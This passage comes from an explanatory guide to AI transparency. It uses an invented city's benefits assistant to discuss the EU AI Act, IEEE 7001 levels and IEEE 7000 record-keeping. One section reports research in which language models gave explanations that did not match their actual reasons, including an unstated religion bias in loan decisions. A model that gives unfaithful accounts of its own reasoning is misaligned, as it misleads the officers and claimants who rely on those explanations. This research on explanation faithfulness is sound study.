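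These rights are worth having, but they are less demanding than the city's own requirement. The claimant has to know about Article 86 and write to the city. The city could then reply that the assistant had summarised her documents and recommended refusal, and that her income was too high. That reply might well satisfy the article without telling her that the assistant had mistaken a back payment for regular wages. Under the city's own 80% requirement, every claimant with a flagged claim receives a notice that gives the main reason.

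### Notices and marks on AI-generated content

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Its duties fall on different parties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
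- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, though text that has gone through human review under someone's editorial responsibility is exempt.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform the people exposed to them.

The duty to mark output has the largest effect on engineering. A mark can be a label in a file's metadata or a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Marks are easy to lose. Metadata, for example, is lost when an officer copies a paragraph from the assistant into a letter template or prints the letter. The city would do best to choose a model whose supplier builds marking in, and to check that its own software does not remove the marks.

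The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final code on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary and sets out practical steps for providers and deployers. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts wrote it. The Commission had also published draft guidelines on the Article 50 duties for comment, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. A team should check for an adopted version before relying on the draft.

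Following the code does not prove compliance with the marking and labelling duties. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Commission assesses whether following the code is enough to ensure compliance. If it decides it is not, it may impose common rules.

Article 50 does almost nothing for the claimant. She never interacts with the assistant, and her refusal letter is not a publication on a matter of public interest. The letter's text may carry a hidden mark, but she is unlikely to run detection software on it.

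### Documentation of general-purpose models

The provider of the language model underlying the assistant also has duties. Article 53 covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The provider must keep technical documentation that the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) and national authorities can ask to see. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

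The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, sets out the documentation duties in a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's design, distribution, intended uses, training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. It marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers" such as the city. Authorities must request their items for a stated purpose, while downstream providers can get theirs without showing that they are investigating anything. Companies that sign the code also agree to answer downstream providers' reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

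The form handles trade secrets sensibly by specifying who may see each item, so the supplier does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The city should ask for the downstream part before it signs a contract. That part describes what kinds of input the model accepts, what the supplier considers acceptable use and broadly where the training data came from. The supplier has probably never tested how often the model mistakes a back payment for a salary, so the city will have to measure that itself.

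### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. The transparency duties now stand as follows.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
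|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation (Art. 53) | Model provider | AI Office, authorities, downstream providers; training summary to the public | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| Notice of interaction with AI (Art. 50) | Provider | People who interact with the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks (Art. 50) | Provider | Anyone with detection software | 2 August 2026; older systems by 2 December 2026 |
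| Disclosure of deepfakes and public-interest text (Art. 50) | Deployer | People exposed to the content | 2 August 2026 |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Provider | Authorities, notified bodies | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging (Art. 12) | Provider | Both parties' monitoring staff, authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of a high-risk system (Art. 26) | Deployer | People subject to its decisions | 2 December 2027 |

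The 2027 dates apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as the assistant. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the four-month grace period for marking covered only systems already on the market before 2 August. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, stresses that the other Article 50 duties had no grace period. The whole of Article 50 therefore applies by December 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules on 2 August.

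The city may have much longer to comply than the table suggests. A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the city launched its assistant this month and left the design alone, it could use the assistant for more than three and a half years without the documentation, logs or instructions that the Act will eventually require. But replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change, and few cities will want to keep a 2026 model until 2030.

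The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, and the exemption for existing systems probably also covers the city, so a claimant refused today cannot count on that right.

She has a better chance under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes alone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a computer-generated score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. That ruling might apply to the city, because the officer has six minutes and almost always follows the flag.

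### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The phrase "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13 is about as vague as "appropriate explanation" in the city's first attempt at a requirement. The EU leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that recognised bodies write at the Commission's request. Each takes legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

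A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority must assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then show in another way that it has met the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promotes the presumption as a source of legal certainty. Following a code of practice does not give a provider this presumption.

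The standards are well behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal only in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* also reports. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a team cannot use it to decide what an officer should see on the screen.

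The standard on transparency has had a complicated history. An early list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal, shows a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covering logging, transparency and human oversight ("pr" marks a draft). By July 2026, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), the committee had split it into three:

- Part 1, on logging, went out for comment to national standards bodies in May 2026.
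- Part 2, on transparency, was still in development. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector.
- Part 3, on human oversight, was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

None of the three gives a presumption of conformity yet. The draft prEN 18229-1 is about logs, so a team that still cites it as the transparency standard is citing the wrong document.

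The logging draft is still useful. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) ties the events a team must log to the purposes in Article 12 and links its general requirements to levels of traceability. It also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, so the city should build a log that allows new kinds of event to be added later. The draft relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was also unfinished when Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) described how the two fit together.

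To speed up the process, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard could skip the usual final vote if the round of comments ended in approval, with the comments held over for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. If a claimants' charity spotted a flaw in the transparency section at the comment stage, providers might still get the legal benefit of the flawed text for some time.

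It is also hard for a charity to find out who writes the text. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant asked the Commission about the transparency rules that bind the two bodies and the range of experts on the committee. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman presses the Commission to improve matters. The request seems well founded, because this committee will in effect decide how much an officer or a tribunal can see.

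### Could the IEEE standards do the job?

IEEE 7001, available since 2022, defines levels of transparency. It cannot become a harmonised standard directly, because EU law allows only three European bodies to produce these standards, and IEEE is not one of them. The committee's terms of reference allow it to consider standards from other organisations, so it could adopt IEEE 7001 or borrow from it. In 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission's Joint Research Centre examined a selection of IEEE standards and judged them relevant to several of the Act's requirements.

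So far there is little sign that the European standards borrow from IEEE's. The logging draft makes the content of three documents binding, but IEEE 7001 is not among them. IEEE 7000 may be easier to adopt, since its joint edition is already an ISO and IEC standard, and European bodies often adopt those. The same European committee has published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists and is preparing guidance on tools for handling ethical issues. That work is close to what IEEE 7000 requires of a Value Lead.

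In the meantime, a provider can still use IEEE 7001. Where no harmonised standard exists, Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe how the provider met each requirement and to list the other standards it applied. An authority does not have to accept IEEE 7001 as proof, but a provider that can show a defined level and the evidence for it has a stronger case than one that only asserts its system is clear. A provider can also use ISO/IEC 12792, an international classification of the information a provider might disclose, for the same purpose.

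### State laws in the United States

The main American state laws on frontier AI regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, not users such as the city. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

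If the assistant's model came from one of these companies, the city could read the company's safety framework, but it would mostly find plans for preventing catastrophes. These laws are not about harms like a wrongly refused housing claim.

### Does the law help or hinder ethical design?

Critics of legal duties fear that teams will fill in forms instead of thinking. Parts of the Act support this fear. Articles 11 to 13 do not require a team to speak to any claimants. The Act offers small and medium-sized companies a simplified documentation form, which the omnibus extended to companies of the next size up. It also requires the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", for the assessment of fundamental rights. A busy deployer could complete the questionnaire by copying paragraphs from its data protection file, which the omnibus expressly permits. Following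 a list can replace thinking, as in Spiekermann's military project, where the team searched a fighter jet for privacy issues because they were on a list.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes a different objection to the Act, arguing that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only bought time. Those who agree would presumably cut the duties back. But that would only shorten the form to be filled in, and would not by itself lead anyone to talk to claimants.

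Supporters of regulation reply that without it most organisations would do nothing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The delay to the high-risk rules offers some indirect evidence for their view. Providers had known since 2024 that these rules were coming and could have used IEEE 7001 to prepare. Yet by 2026 legislators concluded that applying the rules on time would raise costs too much, and they blamed missing standards and authorities. Those obstacles are real, but a late standard would have caused less trouble if many organisations had already been designing for transparency voluntarily.

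On balance, the case for law is stronger where one organisation needs information from another. Interviews in the invented city would not make a large supplier reveal how its model fails, but a written agreement backed by fines might. The critics are right about the claimant, whom the Act treats mainly as someone to notify. The city learned what she needs, and that her partner might open the letter, only because the method led it to consult people who knew.

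The city can enter the legal duties in its value register with their article numbers and dates, but it should keep them separate from stakeholders' requirements. If it had filed the claimant's notice under "AI Act, August 2026", the finance department would have had a good argument, because of the omnibus, for dropping the notice until the end of 2027. That argument is much harder to make if the entry traces the notice to a claimant who said she would never know what she did wrong.

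## Setting a level of transparency for each group

The city's value register now records what claimants should be able to learn, and the AI Act adds duties towards officers and authorities, but neither settles how much transparency each group should get. IEEE 7001 has a separate transparency scale for each group, so a team can write "level 3 for users" into a specification and somebody else can check the finished system against it.

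The draft standard defined an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to data, with varying amounts of human intervention. The benefits assistant seems to qualify, even though an officer makes the final decision. IEEE's published scope includes economic, psychological and reputational harm as well as physical harm.

### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

Winfield and colleagues describe what each of the five groups needs:

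- Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict what it will do next.
- The wider public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence that the system meets its specification and that it suits its purpose.
- Accident investigators need to reconstruct the events before a failure, ideally including the system's internal decisions.
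- Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups receive, plus evidence of how the maker runs its business, such as certified quality management.

The claimant fits badly into this scheme. She does not operate the assistant, so she would probably count as a member of the public. At the lowest level of the public's scale, the system identifies itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings about the data it records, but explanations of particular decisions appear only on the users' scale. A city that took the group names literally would explain each flag to the officer and tell the claimant only that a computer was involved. The city should instead treat claimants as a second set of users.

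Each scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the highest level the drafters thought achievable. Each level above 0 describes a property of the system, its documents or the process of making it. An assessor checks whether that property is demonstrably present, rather than measuring an amount of transparency. For example, the assessor might check whether a robot has a function that answers "why did you just do that?"

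The working group also had to decide whether a good system of the time should score well, and it chose to set levels that would challenge designers. Level 1 requires things that a well-designed system would already have or could easily add, while some of the higher levels relied on research that was still unfinished in 2021.

### The levels for users and investigators

Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the draft levels for two groups, covering only robots. The published standard, which IEEE offers free through its GET programme, applies to autonomous systems in general. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the standard's levels for users.

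| Level for users | 2021 draft, for robots | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | General information on how the system works, including its data where relevant |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | Answers to "why?" about specific cases |
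| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The clearest change is at level 5, which the draft left empty. An assistant at that level might explain every flag at length to a new officer but only the unusual ones to an experienced colleague. A team should take its wording from the published text.

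The draft levels for investigators concern what the robot records:

| Level for investigators | 2021 draft, for robots |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions |
| 3 | As level 2, in a format that follows an existing open or industry standard, with high-level decisions added |
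| 4 | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | As level 4, with tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative because each one adds to the same body of evidence. A log that meets level 4 also contains everything level 3 requires, so a single number is enough to describe it.

The draft's levels for users describe separate aids, and one can replace another. For example, a designer may provide a simulation instead of a manual, or both. A specification for users therefore has to list every level required. If it lists only level 3, the supplier could deliver a robot that explains its actions but comes with no instructions.

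Level 3 for investigators was hard to reach in 2021 because there was no general standard for robot logs, although the car industry had one for its recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offered a first draft of an open standard for social robots. The recorder it describes is the robot equivalent of a flight data recorder and stores sensor data, movements and control decisions.

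### Choosing levels by ethical risk

IEEE 7001 defines the levels but leaves the team to choose among them. Winfield and colleagues recommend basing the choice on an ethical risk assessment, and refer to BS 8611, a 2016 British guide to the ethical design of robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) calls BS 8611 almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics, and defines an ethical risk as a possible ethical harm arising from exposure to a hazard.

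An ordinary safety standard for personal care robots covers hazards such as battery charging and incorrect movements. An ethical risk assessment also covers harms such as deception or loss of privacy. For a fictional toy bear, Winfield and Winkle listed the danger that a child would believe the bear cared about them. The team doing the assessment identifies the hazards, works out who they could harm, and changes the design to reduce the risk.

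Risk is a sensible basis for setting each group's level of transparency because more transparency is not always better. Transparency has to be designed in, and it can conflict with privacy and security. A music recommender also needs far less safety evidence than a car's autopilot. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes risk assessment as the opposite face of accident investigation, since it tries to prevent, at the design stage, accidents that an investigator would otherwise have to explain. This suggests that the team can set the level for investigators by asking which records they would need for each serious harm on the list.

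### A cleaning robot for hospitals

Winfield and colleagues illustrate how to choose levels with nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit such places and talk to healthcare workers, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They then write a system transparency specification, which states the level the robot must reach for each group. After that, the company produces a first product design and an ethical risk assessment guided by BS 8611. It repeats this cycle until the design is feasible, suits its customers and deals with the risks.

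nextVac requires levels 1 and 2 for users. It will write a manual on use and maintenance, and provide an interactive online guide for operators and facilities managers. It does not require levels 3 and 4 because the robot has only a few behaviours, and lights and sounds will show which one is under way. For example, a cleaner who sees a "blocked" light has little need to ask the robot why it stopped.

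The public also gets levels 1 and 2. Patients and visitors must be able to tell that the robot is a machine and what it is doing. Physical cues will show where its sensors are, and public information will explain what data it stores and why. The robot will not store personal data.

Safety certifiers get level 3. The company will have the robot certified against relevant safety standards, describe how it validated the design, and supply a simulation of the robot. Accident investigators also get level 3, which for them is a log that includes high-level decisions. The company considers levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

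Lawyers and expert witnesses get level 4, which covers certified quality management, the ethical risk assessment, an ethical governance process and complete audit trails for all three. This is the highest number in the specification, but the scales for each group measure different things, so it does not mean that the robot is more transparent to lawyers than to nurses. The company already had its quality certificate and governance process, so level 4 was fairly cheap.

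The reasons for declining a level are at least as useful as the level numbers. Winfield and colleagues recommend recording these reasons, although their own outline gives them only for users and investigators. The reason given for investigators is debatable. If the robot knocked over a frail patient, a level 3 log would show that it decided to continue down the corridor, but not why. An engineer could probably work out why from the sensor data, as long as the robot has only a few fixed behaviours. NextVac should reconsider level 4 if it later adds navigation software that learns.

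### Levels for the benefits assistant

The invented city needs high levels of transparency because its main risks are wrongly refused claims and hurried officers who accept flags unchecked. Research with real applicants also supports a high level for claimants. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of how applicants see language models in benefits systems, reports that people who got vague explanations of rejections could not correct what was wrong. One participant wondered whether a caseworker would treat money from a relative as unearned income or as a loan. The invented claimant's back payment raises much the same problem.

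The city might set these levels, which are also invented:

| Group | Levels | What the city will provide, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, as users | 1, 3, 4 | Instructions, a reason for each flag and answers to "what if?", because an officer who cannot question a flag will tend to accept it |
| Claimants, treated as users | 1, 3 | A plain description of the assistant and a notice with the main reason, because a wrong refusal could cost them their home |
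| Public | 1, 2 | A statement that the city uses AI and what data it keeps, so that residents can debate the practice |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A description of the system and its validation; higher levels may require code and training data that the supplier controls |
| Investigators | 4 | A log of documents, flags and reasons, because an appeal may come months later |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality management, the risk assessment, governance and audit trails, because some refused claimants will go to a tribunal |

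Officers do not get level 2 because they have only six minutes per claim and will not explore a simulation. The city informs claimants by letter, which does not allow for questions and answers, so they do not get level 4.

The city may be unable to formally claim level 4, its target for investigators. The levels are cumulative, and level 3 requires a log that follows an existing standard, but the logging standards written for AI are still drafts. If the city designed its own format, it could formally claim only level 2, even if the log contained every reason that level 4 requires. It should keep level 4 as the target and record the gap.

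### How much a claim of compliance is worth

A system complies with IEEE 7001 once it reaches level 1 for a single group. The city could give its officers a manual, tell claimants nothing, and still comply.

Winfield and colleagues anticipated this problem. They say it is misleading to state only that a system complies, and they want makers to report the level for each group together with the evidence. They defend the low threshold by arguing that level 1 for one group may be enough for a harmless system in a confined setting. That defence is fair for readers who know the rule, but a buyer who sees "complies with IEEE 7001" in a brochure probably doesn't know it. A public body should therefore state in its tender documents which levels it wants.

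The definitions are also very general, because the same words have to fit a vacuum cleaner and a medical diagnosis system. Winfield and colleagues admit that the working group sometimes struggled to foresee what a given group would want transparency for, and so to decide what to require. They present IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" standard. They hoped that narrower standards for fields such as vehicles and healthcare would add the detail, and said they would see these as a sign of success. The working group itself has shown little sign of producing them so far and, according to IEEE, has no active projects.

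Another complaint is that the standard does not explain how to build any of the features it requires. Winfield and colleagues accept this limitation, but consider the standard's clear processes for specifying and assessing transparency a strength. Teams can work without such instructions. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* used the standard to design the transparent version of a robot experiment, increasing the information the robot gave, adding gestures to its speech and putting up signs around the room. Another team could presumably have met the same provisions with a screen.

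In 2021, critics could also object that nobody knew how to reach some of the higher levels, particularly with systems that learn. Winfield and colleagues replied that an assessment is valuable because it exposes such gaps. Language models have since reversed this problem for the users' scale.

### When any system can answer "why?"

The 2021 paper described "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" as questions beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models now answer both kinds of question fluently without special engineering. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a three-day itinerary in Wellington, New Zealand, and then for explanations. They expected it to do poorly, but it handled a wide range of questions quite well. However, when they asked why it had left out a particular gelato café, it mistakenly listed reasons to go there.

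They also had no information about whether its explanations matched the real reasons for its recommendations. The system appears to reach level 3 of IEEE 7001 because it has a "why?" function, but the standard's definition of transparency allows only honest information relevant to the causes. Winikoff and colleagues found the same weakness in the standard's own example of a medical diagnosis system, which requires answers to "why?" and "what if?" but does not cover how anyone could know that those answers give the actual reasons.

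Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They cannot identify the causes directly by inspecting a large neural network, so they usually test whether an explanation helps predict what the model does when the case changes. For example, if savings caused a refusal, removing the savings from the case should affect the model's answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to its partner, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

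(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

As a hypothetical example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations were therefore informative, but even those from the best models left almost two-thirds of the errors in place.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

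An explanation can also mislead by omission. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) made pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, and looked for differences that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared in its written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In pairs where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a factor. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive reason to reject one application and as acceptable in the other.

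The effect is small, and the model dates from 2025. But a claimant could never discover such a factor from her own letter, because finding it requires comparing many cases.

It is unclear whether models have any information about their own reasons that outsiders lack. Mayne and colleagues think they do, because models' explanations of themselves were more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no evidence of this in *Would this change your answer?* They trained each of two small models to predict whether changing a prompt would alter its own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

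These results do not strictly conflict, since Mayne and colleagues studied ordinary explanations and Karvonen and colleagues studied trained yes-or-no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give open-ended explanations. On new cases, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help a strong predictor either, so the city could not fix the problem by buying one of them.

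People seem to learn something from these explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the explanations improved participants' predictions and made participants more confident.

### A true reason that does not help

An honest explanation of a decision may not be enough to help someone change it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a test case in which a family applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either is enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it is refused again because of the home.

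Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent reasons, correcting any single one almost never helped. Checking whether the stated reason was true identified the useless explanations about as well as chance, but a strong model could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

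In 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, the leading commercial models cited enough of them for a new application to succeed. Results were worse when there were four or more independent reasons. Telling the models to list every rule helped most of the weaker ones. The figures for the rules count every possible combination of circumstances equally, so they do not show how often real applicants are in this position.

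This family needs to know what would have to change, but no level in IEEE 7001 covers that question. Winikoff and colleagues call it a "how to be?" question and include it in their own scoresheet. The city should add an answer to the claimant's notice, even though the standard does not require one.

This also gives the city a reason to delay some accurate notices, as its control on false reasons does when either of two items would be enough to cause a flag. If a notice named only one of them, the claimant could fix that item and still be flagged. The officer who reviews a held notice should look for a second reason and include both.

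### Writing honesty into the levels

The city can keep the levels in its table but should specify what each one requires. For level 3, a "why?" answer should count only if it passes the repeated-run check that the city already uses for its notices. For level 4, the software can remove the back payment, run the claim again several times and show the officer the results. It should not ask the model to predict what it would do without the payment.

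Advice to claimants needs the same treatment. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts a model's proposed change to a case as faithful only if it reverses the model's own prediction. The city could apply this rule to every suggestion before putting it in a notice, but it should also check that the claimant can honestly follow the suggestion.

For investigators, level 4 requires the log to contain the reasons for decisions. If the city stored the model's explanations under the heading "reasons", a tribunal might take them for established facts. The log should label them as explanations generated by the model and show the results of the repeated runs beside them.

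Winikoff and colleagues want every specification to state how reliable the explanations are and what the makers did to ensure this. They also suggest a test that an outsider could carry out by looking for two cases with different outcomes where the explanation mentions only features that both cases share. Suppose the assistant flags one claimant with the explanation that her savings are too high, but passes another with the same savings. The savings cannot be the whole reason for the flag, so the city should not claim level 3 for that notice.

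## Deciding what to record, share and withhold

The invented city now has a register of requirements, a list of legal duties and a level of transparency for each group. It still has to decide what information each group gets, when they get it, and what stays inside the organisation. IEEE 7000 covers these decisions in its fifth process, transparency management.

### The transparency management process

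Winkler's *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (2023) describes transparency management in IEEE 7000 as an essential support process that underlies all the others, so it has to start when they do. The joint edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022), puts it last, in clause 11, which could mislead a team into leaving transparency until the design is finished.

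Winkler wants teams to make their findings and decisions traceable at every stage, from the first analysis of the system's setting to the final requirements. In practice, these findings and decisions are the inputs to transparency management, and the outputs are whatever reaches a stakeholder, such as a notice, a briefing or a published summary. The city might keep these records, which are invented:

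| IEEE 7000 process | What to record at the time | Who may need it later |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the system and its setting | Officers have six minutes per claim; an outside supplier provides the model | Councillors, auditors |
| Finding and ranking values | Whom the team interviewed, who declined, and who disagreed with the ranking | Tenants' advisers, councillors |
| Writing requirements | The 80% threshold and the reason for choosing it | Claimants' groups, auditors |
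| Risk-based design | The controls the team rejected, and the risk that remains | Officers, tribunals |

Most of this is hard to recover a year after launch.

Winkler gives several reasons for keeping a proper record. Designing a system to influence how people see and do things is invasive, and can shift power from users to engineers even when the engineers mean well. The record also makes possible misuses visible, and can reveal "problem-solution inversion", in which a team picks a solution before it understands the problem. If the city signed its contract in March and interviewed its first claimant in June, the dates alone would show this. Above all, Winkler argues, traceability lets practitioners take responsibility for what they build.

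Winkler compared IEEE 7000 with value sensitive design, an older and more widely studied approach, and found that only IEEE 7000 had a method for this. Winkler helped write the standard, and the comparison doesn't show that the method works. Still, IEEE 7000 gives more practical help to a team that wants to be transparent about its own decisions.

The transparency manager, one of the project roles that IEEE 7000 defines, is the obvious person to run the process. Other people will have to produce much of the material, because only the developers can say what the log contains and only the executives can explain their ranking. The transparency manager needs enough authority to release a document that embarrasses the council. If the city gives the job to its press office, the public will probably hear more about the shorter backlog than about wrongly refused claims.

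### From the register to three kinds of document

Most of the material for disclosure comes from the value register. Spiekermann and Winkler extend its chain of entries into the product roadmap, which sets out what the developers will build and when. The organisation can then see how it ranked features that serve values against other features, and whether tests of the system confirmed the expected benefits. It can also explain why it took or failed to take a particular decision.

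A complete register will therefore contain entries that people would rather not publish. Suppose the city's register showed that the team had postponed the claimant's notice for six months to finish a dashboard for managers. If the team expects every entry to be published, it will stop recording decisions like that one, so the full register should stay internal but open to auditors.

Partners need less than the register contains, though often in more technical detail than the public would want, and a public statement has to be short and plain. The control against false reasons shows how the three differ. All the figures here are invented:

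- *Internal record:* "The software repeats each assessment five times without the named item. It holds the notice if the flag appears in three or more runs. In the last quarter it held 60 of 500 notices."
- *Information for the supplier:* "In 22 of the 60 held cases, the model had named an item that made no difference. We attach made-up claims that reproduce the fault."
- *Public statement:* "Before we send you a reason, our software tests it. If the test fails, an officer works out the reason and writes to you."

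The public version leaves out almost everything, which is fine as long as what remains does not mislead. The sentence "An officer reviews every decision" would be true in the invented city, but it would mislead most readers, because the review takes six minutes and the officer nearly always follows the flag. The draft of IEEE 7001 requires information to be neither false nor deceptive, so the city should either mention the six minutes or drop the sentence.

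The public statement should also explain what the designers were trying to achieve. In *Transparency in Responsible Design*, Vermaas (2019) argues that engineers should tell stakeholders which goals their designs are meant to achieve. Vermaas welcomes approaches such as value sensitive design but warns that they can make engineers overconfident. The city's team, for example, might be so sure that reducing overpayments is a good goal that it never thinks to mention it.

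The city also needs information from its partners. Spiekermann lists what an organisation should explore with an outside AI provider before going ahead: collaborating on the algorithm's design, having a say in the choice of training data, jointly ensuring the quality of that data, controlling how the system's logic evolves, and checking that its conclusions are transparent enough. A city that rents a general-purpose language model is too late to influence the choice of training data, but it can check for itself whether the reasons the model gives are sound.

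An organization also needs to know what its partners do with the data it sends them. Spiekermann imagines a webshop owner named Peter who passes his customers' purchases to a credit card company for billing. The activist Wolfie Christl reported in 2017 that Visa had provided data on 14 billion purchases to the data broker Oracle, which combined them with other data to help companies target consumers. Peter would want to know this if he sells products that his customers would rather keep private. The invented city sends payslips and bank statements to its supplier, so it can't honestly tell claimants who sees their data until the supplier discloses what it does with those documents.

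### A checklist of information: ISO/IEC 12792

A team that works only from its register will disclose only what somebody thought of. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), published in November 2025 as ISO/IEC 12792, offers a way to look for gaps. It defines and sorts the "information elements" that an organisation might disclose about any AI system, and groups them into four levels:

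| Level | What it covers | Example from the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumers' needs | How the assistant changes the officers' work |
| System | Purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, governance, technical characteristics, quality and performance | A ban on using the assistant to reclaim past payments |
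| Model | Type of technology, dependence on other models, how the makers built it, data used, correctness | The name and version of the rented language model |
| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation and maintenance of the data | The old claims the city used to test the assistant |

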